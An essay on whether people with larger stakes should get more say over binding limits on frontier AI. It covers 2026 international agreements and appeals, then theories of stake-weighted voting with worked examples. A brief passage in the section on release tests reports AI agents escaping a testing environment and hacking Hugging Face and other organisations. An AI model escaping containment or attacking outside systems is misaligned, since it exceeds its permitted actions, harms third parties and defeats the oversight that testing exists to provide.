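# Should those with more at stake have more say over limits on frontier AI?

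## What is being decided, and who has a say now

Frontier AI usually means the most capable current general-purpose AI systems. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them at great expense. A frontier AI limit is a binding rule that caps, slows, forbids or sets conditions on the development of these systems. Supporters of limits point to the harm the systems could do through accident or misuse, while opponents point to the medicine, schooling and economic growth that a limit might delay. Both effects would reach people who live far from any laboratory, so it matters who has a say, meaning formal influence over the decision, such as a vote, a seat or a veto.

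### What a limit could look like

The simplest limit to state is a cap on training, which would forbid any training run that uses more than a fixed number of calculations. Developers make a model by running an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data, adjusting the model slightly at each step. An inspector can in principle estimate the total from the number of specialised chips, their speed and how long they ran. A cap limits capability only roughly, because methods improve and the same number of calculations yields a more capable model a few years later. Whoever administers the cap has to keep lowering it to hold capability where it is.

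A timed pause stops all work above some level of capability for a set period or until some condition is met. In November 2026, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wrote that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), according to the American broadcaster VOA. Her proposal combines a pause that could be lifted with a permanent ban.

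Under a release test, a developer may train a model but may not offer it to the public until independent evaluators have found that it stays below an agreed level of danger, for instance in helping an attacker break into computer networks. This limits development indirectly, since a company that cannot sell a model has less reason to pay for one. It also does not prevent harm before release. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed in July that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that some of their models had hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

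A company's promise to test or to wait is not a limit in this sense, because the company can take it back.

### Who decides at the end of 2026

No single limit on frontier AI binds all the world's leading developers, so the decision to train or release a model rests first with the company that owns it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all called in September for AI development to slow, The Straits Times reported. Each could slow his own company but not the others, which is the usual argument for a rule that binds them all.

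So far the companies have accepted a set of pledges. On 9 November ten of them, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a declaration in Paris with the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories undertake to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the findings that are not sensitive. They also promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so the promise is only as strict as those standards. According to *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, the companies also agreed to give early warnings and to shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit added that Google, Meta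 and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

Most of the leading developers operate under American or Chinese law, so Washington and Beijing could impose a limit on them. At a summit in Washington in late September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. It is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two governments also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was not clear which incidents would qualify or what either side would have to tell the other. Nothing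 in the arrangement lets the two governments set a rule together, and Trump showed no wish to. He told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", because it led China by at least a year and he meant to keep it that way (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that both countries should strengthen coordination against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The most specific result was reported a day later, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that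 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA noted that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. It covers only the military use of AI and would not limit what developers train or release. A further exchange under the dialogue was due by November, according to the September fact sheet, but it is unclear whether officials held a session apart from the leaders' meeting.

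One binding rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and Washington imposed it alone. It further restricts China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to the news analysis *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. This export control is closer to a limit on frontier AI than anything in the dialogue. Like a cap on training, it limits computing power, but it targets one country's developers, and their government had no say in it.

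Most other governments have a say only through forums without binding force. The UN Security Council held a session on AI on 23 September, at which Altman and Amodei urged governments to cooperate. The Council can in principle pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them. The UN also runs an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which next meets in New York in May 2027. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the UN debate, said that 128 delegations had raised AI this year, up from five delegations four years ago (Reuters, in Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026).

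The broadest joint position to come out of that week is an appeal that President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

- that companies adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks;
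- that governments and regional organisations coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation;
- that UN member states explore creating an institution able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain thresholds of capability.

The first request is weaker than the release test described above because it would require developers to test their models but not to withhold those that fail. The appeal is also not binding. It creates no agency and names no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) observed, and it does not ask outright for a slowdown.

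Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported the appeal at its launch, according to the Finnish-language announcement by the President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Two were from Finland, and the president of the European Commission also signed. The list remains open, so the number may have risen. The signatories included leaders from Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and Türkiye. Kenya and South Africa were the only African countries represented, and no leader from Latin America or South Asia signed. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). France has since signed the Paris declaration, which mentions the appeal approvingly. Trump opposes any form of what he calls "globalist regulation" of the technology.

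Matthias Spielkamp, who directs the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, thinks the appeal is misdirected. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that governments are losing control of the companies, not of the technology. In his view, a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, but the European Union and the United States could act at once by enforcing existing European legislation and laws against computer attacks, and by making developers liable. This would probably be quicker, but it would leave the decision with Brussels and Washington, and the governments that spoke up in New York that week were complaining about just this kind of arrangement.

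### What other governments asked for

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the statements that governments outside the Western AI powers and China made at the UN in September. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the most general claim, that AI will affect every state and so needs rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked for Africa to help write the rules and linked the request to the continent's critical minerals. The Democratic Republic of Congo made a similar link, naming cobalt. Its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had too little part in creating.

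Lamola and Mottley make similar demands for different reasons. Mottley's reason is that AI will affect every country, which applies even to a state that contributes nothing to the industry. Lamola's is that African states supply minerals and so have something to bargain with, an argument that a state without cobalt could not use.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his government takes the calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". The worry is presumably that a pause or a cap, even one that looks even-handed, could lock in the lead of those already ahead. Countries and companies with powerful systems would keep them, while latecomers would lose the chance to build their own and have to buy access on whatever terms the owners set.

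Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, delivering a statement for President Bola Tinubu, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that AI could be used in war but said it could also help health care, education, farming and the economy. The International Monetary Fund estimates that, under the right conditions, AI could enlarge Sub-Saharan Africa's economy by about 4% over the next decade, Dunya News reported.

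India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and deploy them according to its own goals. Such a right mainly protects a country from common rules, whereas Mottley asked for Barbados to have a say in them. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, went further than Jaishankar and promised not to regulate in advance, arguing that control over innovation gives some people the power to limit what everyone else can create.

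These are short passages from speeches that cover many subjects, and they are better evidence of what governments fear than of which institutions they would accept. None of the passages that Jahangir and Hendrix quote proposes a voting rule. Even Mottley's phrase leaves this open, since an opportunity to shape a rule could mean a vote or only a chance to comment before others decide.

### By state, by person or by stake

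Mottley's argument that states should have a say because they are affected is a version of what political philosophers call the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. A narrower view gives a say only to those whom the rule binds. For a cap on training, those would be the developers and the states whose laws govern them, which would leave out a nurse in Lagos who has to live with the results.

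Even if the wider principle correctly identifies who should have a say, it doesn't specify how much say they should have. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants developing nations to have an equal voice on AI, but equality can mean at least two things. The UN General Assembly gives each state one vote, so Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, counts for as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. If each person had one vote instead, India would cast about five thousand votes for every one that Barbados cast. Counting by states also hides disagreement within them. Trump and Ansari are both American citizens and want opposite things from a limit, but a single American vote could express only one of their views.

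Both of these rules ignore how much the decision matters to each person or state that votes. A two-year pause might barely affect one person, deprive another of a treatment that would otherwise have come in time, and spare a third a serious harm. A person's stake is how much better or worse their interests fare under one option than under another. In 2010 the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it.

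## The principle that power should be proportional to stakes

When every vote counts the same, a majority with little at stake can impose a heavy loss on a minority. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's *Democracy and Proportionality* therefore proposes replacing equal power with power proportional to each person's stakes.

Power here can be a vote, a veto or a right to leave. The two writers understand the interests behind a stake as human flourishing, not only money. Feeling strongly about an issue does not entitle anyone to extra power. Someone who hates the look of a bridge in a country they will never visit has hardly any stake in it.

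### Who votes, and with how many votes

Democratic theorists usually treat who belongs to the electorate and how power is divided within it as separate problems. The proportionality principle settles both. Everyone with a stake, however small, gets some power, and no one else does. A person with twice as much to gain or lose as another gets twice as much power. If ten people have equal stakes, each has a tenth of the power. If one of the ten has nine times as much at stake as each of the others, that person has half of it.

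The result of a vote can depend on where the boundary of the electorate is drawn. In *Democracy and the Common Good*, a doctoral thesis on stake-weighted voting, Berndt Rasmussen (2013) describes Stockholm's 2006 referendum on whether to make a congestion tax permanent. About 53% voted yes. Many people in the surrounding municipalities regularly drove into the city and thought they should have had a vote too. Fourteen municipalities held their own referendums, in which about 60% voted no. Counting all the votes together would have produced a majority of about 52.5% against the tax. Either boundary treats everyone inside it as equally affected and everyone outside it as unaffected. Weighting votes by stakes would avoid this, since a daily commuter from the suburbs would get more votes than a suburban pensioner who visits twice a year.

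Brighouse and Fleurbaey think it reasonable to assume that all citizens have comparable stakes in a country's main elections, so proportional power there amounts to one person, one vote. They add that every election so far has used unequal weights, since members of the electorate get one vote each and the rest of humanity gets zero. Shareholders' meetings go further by giving each owner votes in proportion to their shares.

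This view also makes it easier to explain why the world is divided into countries, regions and towns. If democracy simply meant equal power for all citizens, the whole world would have to vote on every town's bus routes. Most people find it natural for the town to decide, because its residents are the ones mainly affected. By the same reasoning, everyone should share in a decision that affects everyone, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that their principle "cries out for the establishment of some kind of world government". They say this in passing, to show how far the present map of political power is from the ideal, and do not describe the government they have in mind. A limit on frontier AI is a good candidate for such a decision, since it would affect people almost everywhere. But stakes belong to individuals, so the principle does not make states the natural voters, and a state's votes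 could at best stand in for those of its people.

At the other extreme, only one person has a stake in a matter, such as what she thinks or where she lives. Under the principle, she should then have all the power over it. A vote by her neighbours on whether someone may beat her would violate the principle, however the votes were weighted. Brighouse and Fleurbaey conclude that individual rights and democracy have the same source, whereas many theorists treat rights as a constraint that protects people from democracy. When one person's activity harms others, as pollution does, the others acquire a stake and the person's right may be limited to some extent. Brighouse and Fleurbaey apply the principle to any decision, from scratching one's nose to pushing the nuclear button, including decisions in firms and families, which is more controversial than applying it to public votes.

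More recent work by one of the two supports giving less say to people with small stakes. *Optimal enfranchisement* (Fleurbaey and Lojkine, 2025) asks who should have the vote when a decision affects some people more than others. If nothing known beforehand distinguishes one person's likely opinion from another's, the best electorate consists only of those with the highest stakes, and it is smaller the more concentrated the stakes are. But when all voters independently favour "yes" with the same probability, and that probability is not one half, adding voters raises the chance of a right decision, which favours a larger electorate. Because a franchise either includes or excludes each person, someone with a tiny stake might reasonably get no vote under it, but a vote with a tiny weight under the 2010 principle.

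### Equal respect, autonomy and better outcomes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey sketch three arguments for their principle. The arguments start from different values and could succeed or fail separately.

The argument from equal respect starts from a premise most democrats accept, that people owe one another equal respect and their shared institutions should therefore give everyone's interests equal consideration. Many theorists infer that everyone should have equal power. According to Brighouse and Fleurbaey, the inference works only when stakes are roughly equal. When stakes are very unequal, equal power lets people with little at stake overrule those with a great deal to lose, whose interests then get less consideration than they deserve. If so, equal consideration requires that power be proportional to stakes.

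"Democracy and Proportionality," by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, argues mainly against the philosopher Thomas Christiano. Christiano defends equal power over matters that people can only settle together, because everyone's interests deserve equal consideration. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept this premise but think it supports proportional power better than equal power. They also consider how much respect people receive, not only whether everyone receives the same amount. A national government that overrules every village on village matters treats all villagers equally but shows none of them much respect.

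Unequal votes have a bad reputation, partly because of John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher who wanted to give educated people several votes each. Brighouse and Fleurbaey call his scheme unacceptable but deny that this rules out every other unequal scheme. There is some evidence that people see the difference. Berndt Rasmussen reports an experiment by Dimdins and colleagues, who asked participants to imagine a city vote on a construction site. Residents had different stakes, based on either how much the value of their apartments would change or how close they lived to the site. Participants ranked several voting schemes and preferred those that gave more votes to the groups with more at stake. But because the vote was imaginary, participants had no votes of their own to lose. They also had to accept the experimenters' way of measuring stakes, which real voters might well dispute.

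The argument from autonomy starts with decisions that concern only one person, who has more autonomy if she makes them herself. Brighouse and Fleurbaey extend this to decisions that concern several people, where they think autonomy is better served if those with greater stakes have more power. If everyone had equal power over everything, they would be equally autonomous, but only slightly, because the collective would rule every part of their lives. Moving towards proportional power would give each person more control over the matters that affect them most.

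The argument becomes doubtful when it is extended from one person to many. Someone who decides alone controls the result, but a voter among millions has almost no control, even with a hundred times the usual number of votes. The argument is therefore strong for villages and marriages but rather weak for a decision in which billions of people have a stake. If votes on a worldwide limit on AI should be proportional to stakes, the reason probably has more to do with respect or results than with control.

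The argument from better outcomes has two premises. The first is that a voting rule is better if it reliably picks the option that does the most good, on some consistent measure of social good. The second is that majority voting does this when each person's number of votes is proportional to their stake and people vote for what is best for them. The second premise is mathematical, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a version of it.

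An example from Berndt Rasmussen shows what can go wrong when votes aren't weighted by stakes. A pub's customers vote on whether to show golf or football, whether to charge for entry in exchange for cheaper drinks, and whether to allow smoking. A third of the customers desperately want football, another third refuse to pay for entry, and the rest are allergic to smoke. On each question, the other two thirds slightly prefer the opposite. Equal votes therefore produce golf, an entrance fee and smoking, and nobody turns up. If each group's votes reflected how much it cared about each question, the pub would show football, charge no entrance fee and forbid smoking.

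### The theorem and its proof

The theorem needs a measure of how well each person's interests fare. I(x) is the level of a person's interests under option x, and I(y) is the level under option y. A function f converts these levels into social value. Brighouse and Fleurbaey require f to be concave, meaning each further unit of interest adds no more value than the one before. They also take for granted that f increases, so being better off always has more value.

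The square root is one such function. Raising a person from 1 to 4 units of interest adds one unit of value, because the square root rises from 1 to 2. Raising a person from 4 to 9 also adds one unit of value, but takes five units of interest instead of three. The same gain therefore counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism.

In a choice between x and y, each person's voting weight is

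|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference matters, not its sign. According to the theorem, if everyone votes for the option that better serves their interests, the option with more weighted votes also has the greater total of f(I) across the population.

To see why, divide the voters into those who fare better under x and those who fare better under y. Anyone who fares equally well under both has a weight of zero. Each person in the x group casts as many votes for x as the value they would gain from having x instead of y, so the votes for x add up to that group's total gain. Likewise, the votes for y add up to the total the y group would lose from having x instead of y. Option x wins if the gains are greater than the losses, which is also when total value is greater under x than under y. In symbols, the votes for x minus the votes for y equal the sum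 of f(I(x)) minus the sum of f(I(y)). If the two sums are equal, the vote is a tie and total value is the same under both options.

The proof is short because the weights already contain most of the answer. Brighouse and Fleurbaey acknowledge that their result does little more than illustrate the known point that voting paradoxes disappear once one can compare how much different people gain. They add the idea of building these comparisons into the votes, whereas economists usually leave them to an abstract calculation of social welfare.

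Consider three people, A, B and C, who choose between x and y, with the square root as f.

| Person | Interests under x | Interests under y | Votes for | Raw stake | Priority-weighted stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | y | 8 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| B | 81 | 64 | x | 17 | 9 − 8 = 1 |
| C | 36 | 30.25 | x | 5.75 | 6 − 5.5 = 0.5 |
| Result | | | x by 2 to 1 | x by 22.75 to 8 | y by 2 to 1.5 |

With equal votes, B and C outvote A and the group chooses x. Weighting by raw stakes also gives x, by a larger margin, because B alone would lose 17 units under y while A would gain only 8. This agrees with the simple totals, which are 118 under x and 103.25 under y. With the square root, A's gain is worth 2 and the losses of B and C together are worth only 1.5, so y wins by half a vote. That margin equals the difference between the totals of the square roots, which are 16 under x and 16.5 under y.

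A is by far the worst off of the three, and each unit that A gains counts about four times as much as each unit that B loses. How much priority to give the worse off is a moral choice, and here it decides the result. If f raised interests to the power of three quarters instead of one half, A would still get more votes per unit than B, but x would win by about 6.2 to 4.2. Brighouse and Fleurbaey leave the function to be set by a general theory of justice, because weighting votes by stakes defined without one would sometimes work against justice. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) reject the priority weights, arguing that being badly off is different from being strongly affected.

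Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that giving poorer people more votes may sound odd. They answer that older voting systems gave wealthier people more votes and excluded people without property, partly because only taxpayers were thought to have a stake in politics. In an egalitarian society there would be no poor, and votes on basic issues could be roughly equal. They leave open whether weighting votes by poverty would be a good remedy for an unequal society, although any vote on frontier AI would take place in such a society.

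The theorem also depends on how people vote. Some may vote for what they think is best for everyone, which should do no harm because their votes go to the option that ought to win anyway. In the example, B might decide that A's need matters more and vote for y, which would then win by 3 to 0.5. Mistakes are a bigger problem. Brighouse and Fleurbaey hope that good public discussion will correct false beliefs about what a policy would do. Berndt Rasmussen shows that in a large electorate the rule can tolerate a good deal of error. It almost certainly picks the better option if votes are on average somewhat more likely than chance to go to that option and do not depend too much on one another. A falsehood that millions of people believe would break the second condition.

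Abstention can also distort the result, though under equal votes it sometimes helps. Brighouse and Fleurbaey imagine a minority of 40% with high stakes and a majority of 60% with low stakes. If the whole minority votes and more than a third of the majority abstains, the minority wins, as it would with proportional votes.

Voters also cannot choose an option that is not on the ballot. If the only options were a permanent ban on advanced AI and no limit at all, weighting votes correctly by stakes would select the better of the two, even if a two-year pause were better than both.

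### New weights for each pair of options

When there are three or more options, a person's stake can differ from one pair of options to another. Suppose the choice is between no limit on frontier AI, a two-year pause and a permanent ban, and that someone's only stake is a medical treatment that would arrive next year without a limit. She would lose it under either the pause or the ban, so her stake is large in the choice between no limit and a pause, and zero in the choice between a pause and a ban. Giving her a middling number of votes for the whole decision would give her too little say in the first choice and too much in the second. Brighouse and Fleurbaey therefore require separate weights for every pair of options.

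Berndt Rasmussen works through a case in which three people decide about dinner. She uses numbers to represent the well-being each person gets from each option.

| | Cook | Go out | Order in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer cooking to going out, persons 1 and 2 prefer going out to ordering in, and persons 2 and 3 prefer ordering in to cooking. If each person has one vote, every option loses to another by majority, so no option wins overall. This is the Condorcet paradox.

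Weighted votes remove the circle. Person 3 gets one vote in the choice between cooking and going out, two in the choice between cooking and ordering in, and three in the choice between going out and ordering in. Ordering in beats each of the other options by 3 to 2, while cooking and going out tie at 2 each. These results match the totals in the last row, as the theorem guarantees. If the option with the higher total wins every pair, the options are ranked by their totals, so the results can't form a circle.

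Applying the principle takes a lot of measuring because each pair of options needs its own set of weights. Three options make three pairs, five make ten, and ten make 45. Brighouse and Fleurbaey concede that the work may be difficult or tedious and say that the principle can serve as a rough guide where nobody can apply it in full.

Voters also have a reason to be tactical when there are more than two options. A person who votes against their own interest can only hurt themselves when there are two options, but Berndt Rasmussen finds that with more, someone may gain by doing so in one pair to influence the overall result, although a single voter can at best create a circle. Groups can also trade votes. The weighted rule is therefore certain to choose the best option on the list only if people vote in their own interest on each pair.

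### Experts, and votes that never matter

Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject extending the principle to give more power to people who understand the issue better, which would bring back something like Mill's scheme. Technical knowledge helps a person judge whether a policy will achieve its aim, but it gives them no right to represent other people's interests, and perhaps no better understanding of those interests. Experts should influence the decision by persuading voters. An engineer who trains frontier models could explain what a cap on training would do, but would get only as many votes as their own stake justified. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow an exception where all voters want the same thing and differ only in how much they know.

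Ideally, they would also count some informal influence as part of a person's power and give fewer votes to people who have a lot of it. Charisma, reputation, manipulation, threats, bribes and membership in a large group all let people affect a decision without convincing anyone by good reasons. Since they know of no practical way to adjust votes this way, they would instead forbid or counteract such influence as far as possible and apply the principle only to formal power, such as votes and vetoes. People who cannot use a vote themselves, such as small children and future generations, would have trustees.

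Even formal power is harder to share out than the principle suggests, because a voter can have votes and still be unable to change the result. Suppose one voter has a single vote, three others have two votes each, and an option needs four of the seven votes to win. Any two of the larger voters can pass it without the single vote, while one larger voter and the single vote together have only three. The voter with one vote therefore has no voting power, despite holding a seventh of the votes.

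The same thing happens to B and C in the earlier example. Under the priority weights, A has 2 of the 3.5 votes, or about 57%, so A wins every time. Even if B and C vote together, their combined 43% cannot change the outcome.

The theorem holds for voting weights, but the principle as stated is about power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey respond that the principle is a general guideline and that power need only increase with stakes, not follow an exact formula. They prefer to apply it to weights, partly because power cannot be divided finely in a small group. With two voters, either one has all the power or they share it equally, so no choice of weights can divide it 60/40. In a large electorate, weight and power are nearly the same, so the problem mostly disappears.

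This is a good reply if proportional votes are meant to produce the best outcomes. When A gains more than B and C together lose, the group does best by following A, and it is no defect that B and C cannot prevent this. The reply is less convincing if the reason for proportional votes is respect or autonomy, because B might fairly question whether a vote that can never make a difference shows any respect. The problem would be more serious in a council of a few dozen states than in a worldwide referendum, since a few heavily weighted votes could determine every result.

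### Why vote if someone has measured the stakes?

Whoever assigns the votes must first know how much each person has at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that this official still couldn't calculate the best option without a vote, because stakes "measure the intensity but not the direction of individual interests." An official may know that a decision matters a great deal to someone without knowing which option is better for them.

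In the example of A, B and C, the official might know that A's interests would be at 1 under one option and 9 under the other, without knowing which was which. That is enough to give A two votes, and similar information about the others is enough to give B one vote and C half a vote. Only the voters can then say which option is better for them.

Berndt Rasmussen sets out the division of labour between planner and voters more exactly. To pick the best option directly, a planner would have to know which option is better for each person and by how much, compare these amounts between people, and add them up. To set the weights, the planner needs only the size of each difference and a way to compare it between people. Each vote then shows which option is better for that voter, and counting the weighted votes adds up the differences. Giving priority to the worse off also requires knowing how well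 off each person is.

This works best when an outsider can see how much people have at stake more easily than which outcome would be better for them. People who live next to the site of a planned factory have more at stake than people across town, but some of them want the jobs and others want the quiet. When the same facts reveal both, as when a new road would run through someone's house, the official learns little from the vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey still have a reason to hold it. They think people have an interest in being recognised as capable of running their own lives, and that an official who calculated the right answer for them would not respect this interest.

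The reply is weaker when the direction of someone's stake is unknown because nobody can predict the decision's effects. An official who can't tell whether a pause in AI development would save a person's life or delay their cure probably doesn't know how large that person's stake is either.

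## Rival rules for turning stakes into votes

An official who could measure every stake exactly would still need a rule for turning stakes into votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey give more weight to a gain or loss when it falls on someone badly off. Angell and Huseby, two political theorists, count only how much the decision affects each person. In *Double Voting*, Goodin and Tanasoca (2014) start from the ideal that everyone should have equal power over the world, and would give each person the same total voting power to spread over many decisions. The choice of rule can change which of two people gets more votes.

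### Counting only the effect of the decision

Under Angell and Huseby's Independent Proportionality Criterion, a person's share of the votes on a decision equals their share of the decision's total effect on everyone's interests. The effect on each person depends on how many of their interests the decision touches, how important those interests are to them, and how far the decision advances or sets back those interests. An interest in harming others does not count. The rule is "independent" because a person's votes on one decision don't depend on how many votes they have on others.

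The example has three voters and three proposals. Each voter has an immense amount at stake in one proposal (in bold below) and very little in the other two.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **Yes** | No | No |
| B | No | **Yes** | No |
| C | No | No | **Yes** |

Suppose three voters, A, B and C, each support their own proposal (X, Y and Z respectively) and oppose the other two. With equal votes, every proposal fails by two to one, and each voter loses on the matter they care about most. If votes are instead proportional to stakes, and each voter has 8 units at stake in their own proposal and 1 in each of the others, A has 80% of the votes on X. X therefore passes, and Y and Z pass for the same reason.

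Angell and Huseby defend the rule with the argument from autonomy, though they concede that real cases will often be less clear-cut. They do not aim simply to maximize autonomy. They would reject taking the vote away from a few people even if it increased the autonomy of many others, because everyone has equal moral worth.

### The worry that the rich would gain votes

The rule doesn't limit how many votes one person can have in total. An investor with property in a dozen countries has a stake in the decisions of all twelve, and so would get votes in each. Goodin and Tanasoca object that giving more votes to people with more material interests goes against "the equalizing impulse at the heart of democratic egalitarianism".

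Angell and Huseby agree that the rich should not dominate, but doubt that giving more votes to people with more at stake would let them. A rich man may stand to gain from a new factory, but other people may have an interest in keeping the woods it would replace, or in having cheap housing there instead. There may be many of them, and their interests count even though they own nothing there. The amount of money at stake is also a poor guide to the strength of an interest. A billionaire who loses a fortune on one of many investments may be less affected than a few poor families who lose a place central to their traditional way of life.

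Angell and Huseby add that autonomy matters more for those who have little of it. If a decision could increase the autonomy of either of two people by the same amount, it seems better to help the one who has barely any. This is plausible, but it brings back a kind of priority for the worse off, which they reject when Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose it. They distinguish the two by saying that a principle for distributing autonomy is not a principle of distributive justice. But poor people often have less control over their lives, so in practice the two kinds of priority would often favour the same voters.

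Angell and Huseby admit that some rich people would still have more total influence than some poor people. They accept this because the same would be true of anyone with many strong interests. Their reply is convincing for a single decision about a single factory, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about the investor's total influence, which grows with every country he invests in.

### The same total for everyone

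An equal total deals with that worry directly. Goodin and Tanasoca came to it by asking why dual citizens may vote in two countries when nobody may vote twice in one election. Futility Closet's *Ballot Measures* (2015) gives a parallel case in which Texas lets everyone born there vote in its elections for life. A Texan living in Pennsylvania could then vote in both states, while a native Pennsylvanian could vote in only one. Most people would find this unfair even if it were legal. One remedy would be to let everyone vote in every election everywhere, which Goodin and Tanasoca themselves call visionary.

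Angell and Huseby discuss a version called the Equal Quantum Criterion, which gives people a vote only where they have interests. People divide their vote according to how much they have at stake in each place or issue. For example, someone who owns property in both Australia and the United States may cast a fraction of a vote in each, and the fractions must add up to one.

In the example of X, Y and Z, this produces the same result as Independent Proportionality. Each voter has 10 units at stake in total, so A would put 0.8 of a vote on X and 0.1 on each of the others, and all three proposals would pass. The rules can give different results when some people have more at stake overall than others. Suppose A has 6 units at stake in each of two decisions. B has 3 units at stake in one, C has 3 in the other, and both oppose A. Under Independent Proportionality, A wins each decision by 6 to 3.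 If each person has one vote in total, A casts half a vote on each decision and loses both by 1 to 0.5. If A put the whole vote on one decision, A would only tie there and would lose the other.

B and C would therefore prevail, although each has half as much at stake as A. Goodin and Tanasoca could answer that equality requires accepting this result. They suggest that having many interests is like having expensive tastes, which other people have no duty to satisfy. Angell and Huseby reply that votes are not scarce in the way money is. If you get a vote on a decision that doesn't affect me, I lose nothing. But this reply does not apply to B, who would lose something if A had more votes on the decision they share.

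Angell and Huseby's main objection is that an equal total is "resource fetishism", which means equalising a resource without regard to what it does for people's lives. They imagine Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Both have about the same control over their lives. Each then falls in love with someone in Australia and starts travelling there, so Australian border rules begin to matter to both. France is a nuclear power and has more influence in the world than Sweden, so Albert's vote already gives him more power over the world than Brita's gives her. To equalise that power, Australia would have to give Albert's vote less weight than Brita's, even though its rules affect them equally.

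Angell and Huseby call the example somewhat speculative, because Goodin and Tanasoca do not explain how to measure a state's power. The problem disappears if the rule only requires that the fractions of a vote add up to one, since Albert and Brita could then divide their votes in the same way. But Goodin and Tanasoca cannot easily adopt this weaker rule, because equal power over the world was their reason for objecting to double voting.

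With an equal total, officials wouldn't have to collect details about everyone's interests, which would be difficult and might invade people's privacy. Angell and Huseby grant this practical advantage, but point out that Goodin and Tanasoca present their rule as an ideal, not as a compromise with practical limits.

Goodin later made an exception for bodies that decide only one kind of matter. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, he describes a scheme in which everyone gets the same number of points each year to spend on the votes they care about. (Quadratic voting is a related scheme.) He then argues that ordinary elections don't need points, because a parliament decides so many different matters that people's stakes should roughly even out, which makes one vote each fair. But the decisions of a school board or a water board may always affect the same people most. Goodin thinks it may be necessary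 to weight votes by stakes there, provided that someone can assess the stakes independently, because people would exaggerate their own. A body that only set limits on frontier AI would be more like a water board than a parliament. Goodin would rather avoid the difficulty by creating a higher tier of government with many responsibilities and giving everyone one vote for it.

His co-author, Tanasoca (2025), considers a system in *Proportionality in its place* that leaves the weighing of stakes to citizens instead of building it into the vote count. Citizens first make claims based partly on their own interests, then judge everyone's claims, giving each one weight according to how much the decision affects the person making it. Nobody has to assign unequal votes, but the system relies on people with little at stake to count other people's interests fairly. Weighted votes are meant to protect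 minorities when majorities fail to do this.

### Two objections to priority for the worse off

Angell and Huseby doubt that extra votes for badly off people would reliably make society more just. A disadvantaged man with a mistaken idea of justice might use his extra votes to help elect a president who shares it. If her policies left him even worse off, he would get still more votes at the next election and could use them to keep her in office. Angell and Huseby conclude that whoever assigns the votes would have to know in advance which outcomes would serve people's interests.

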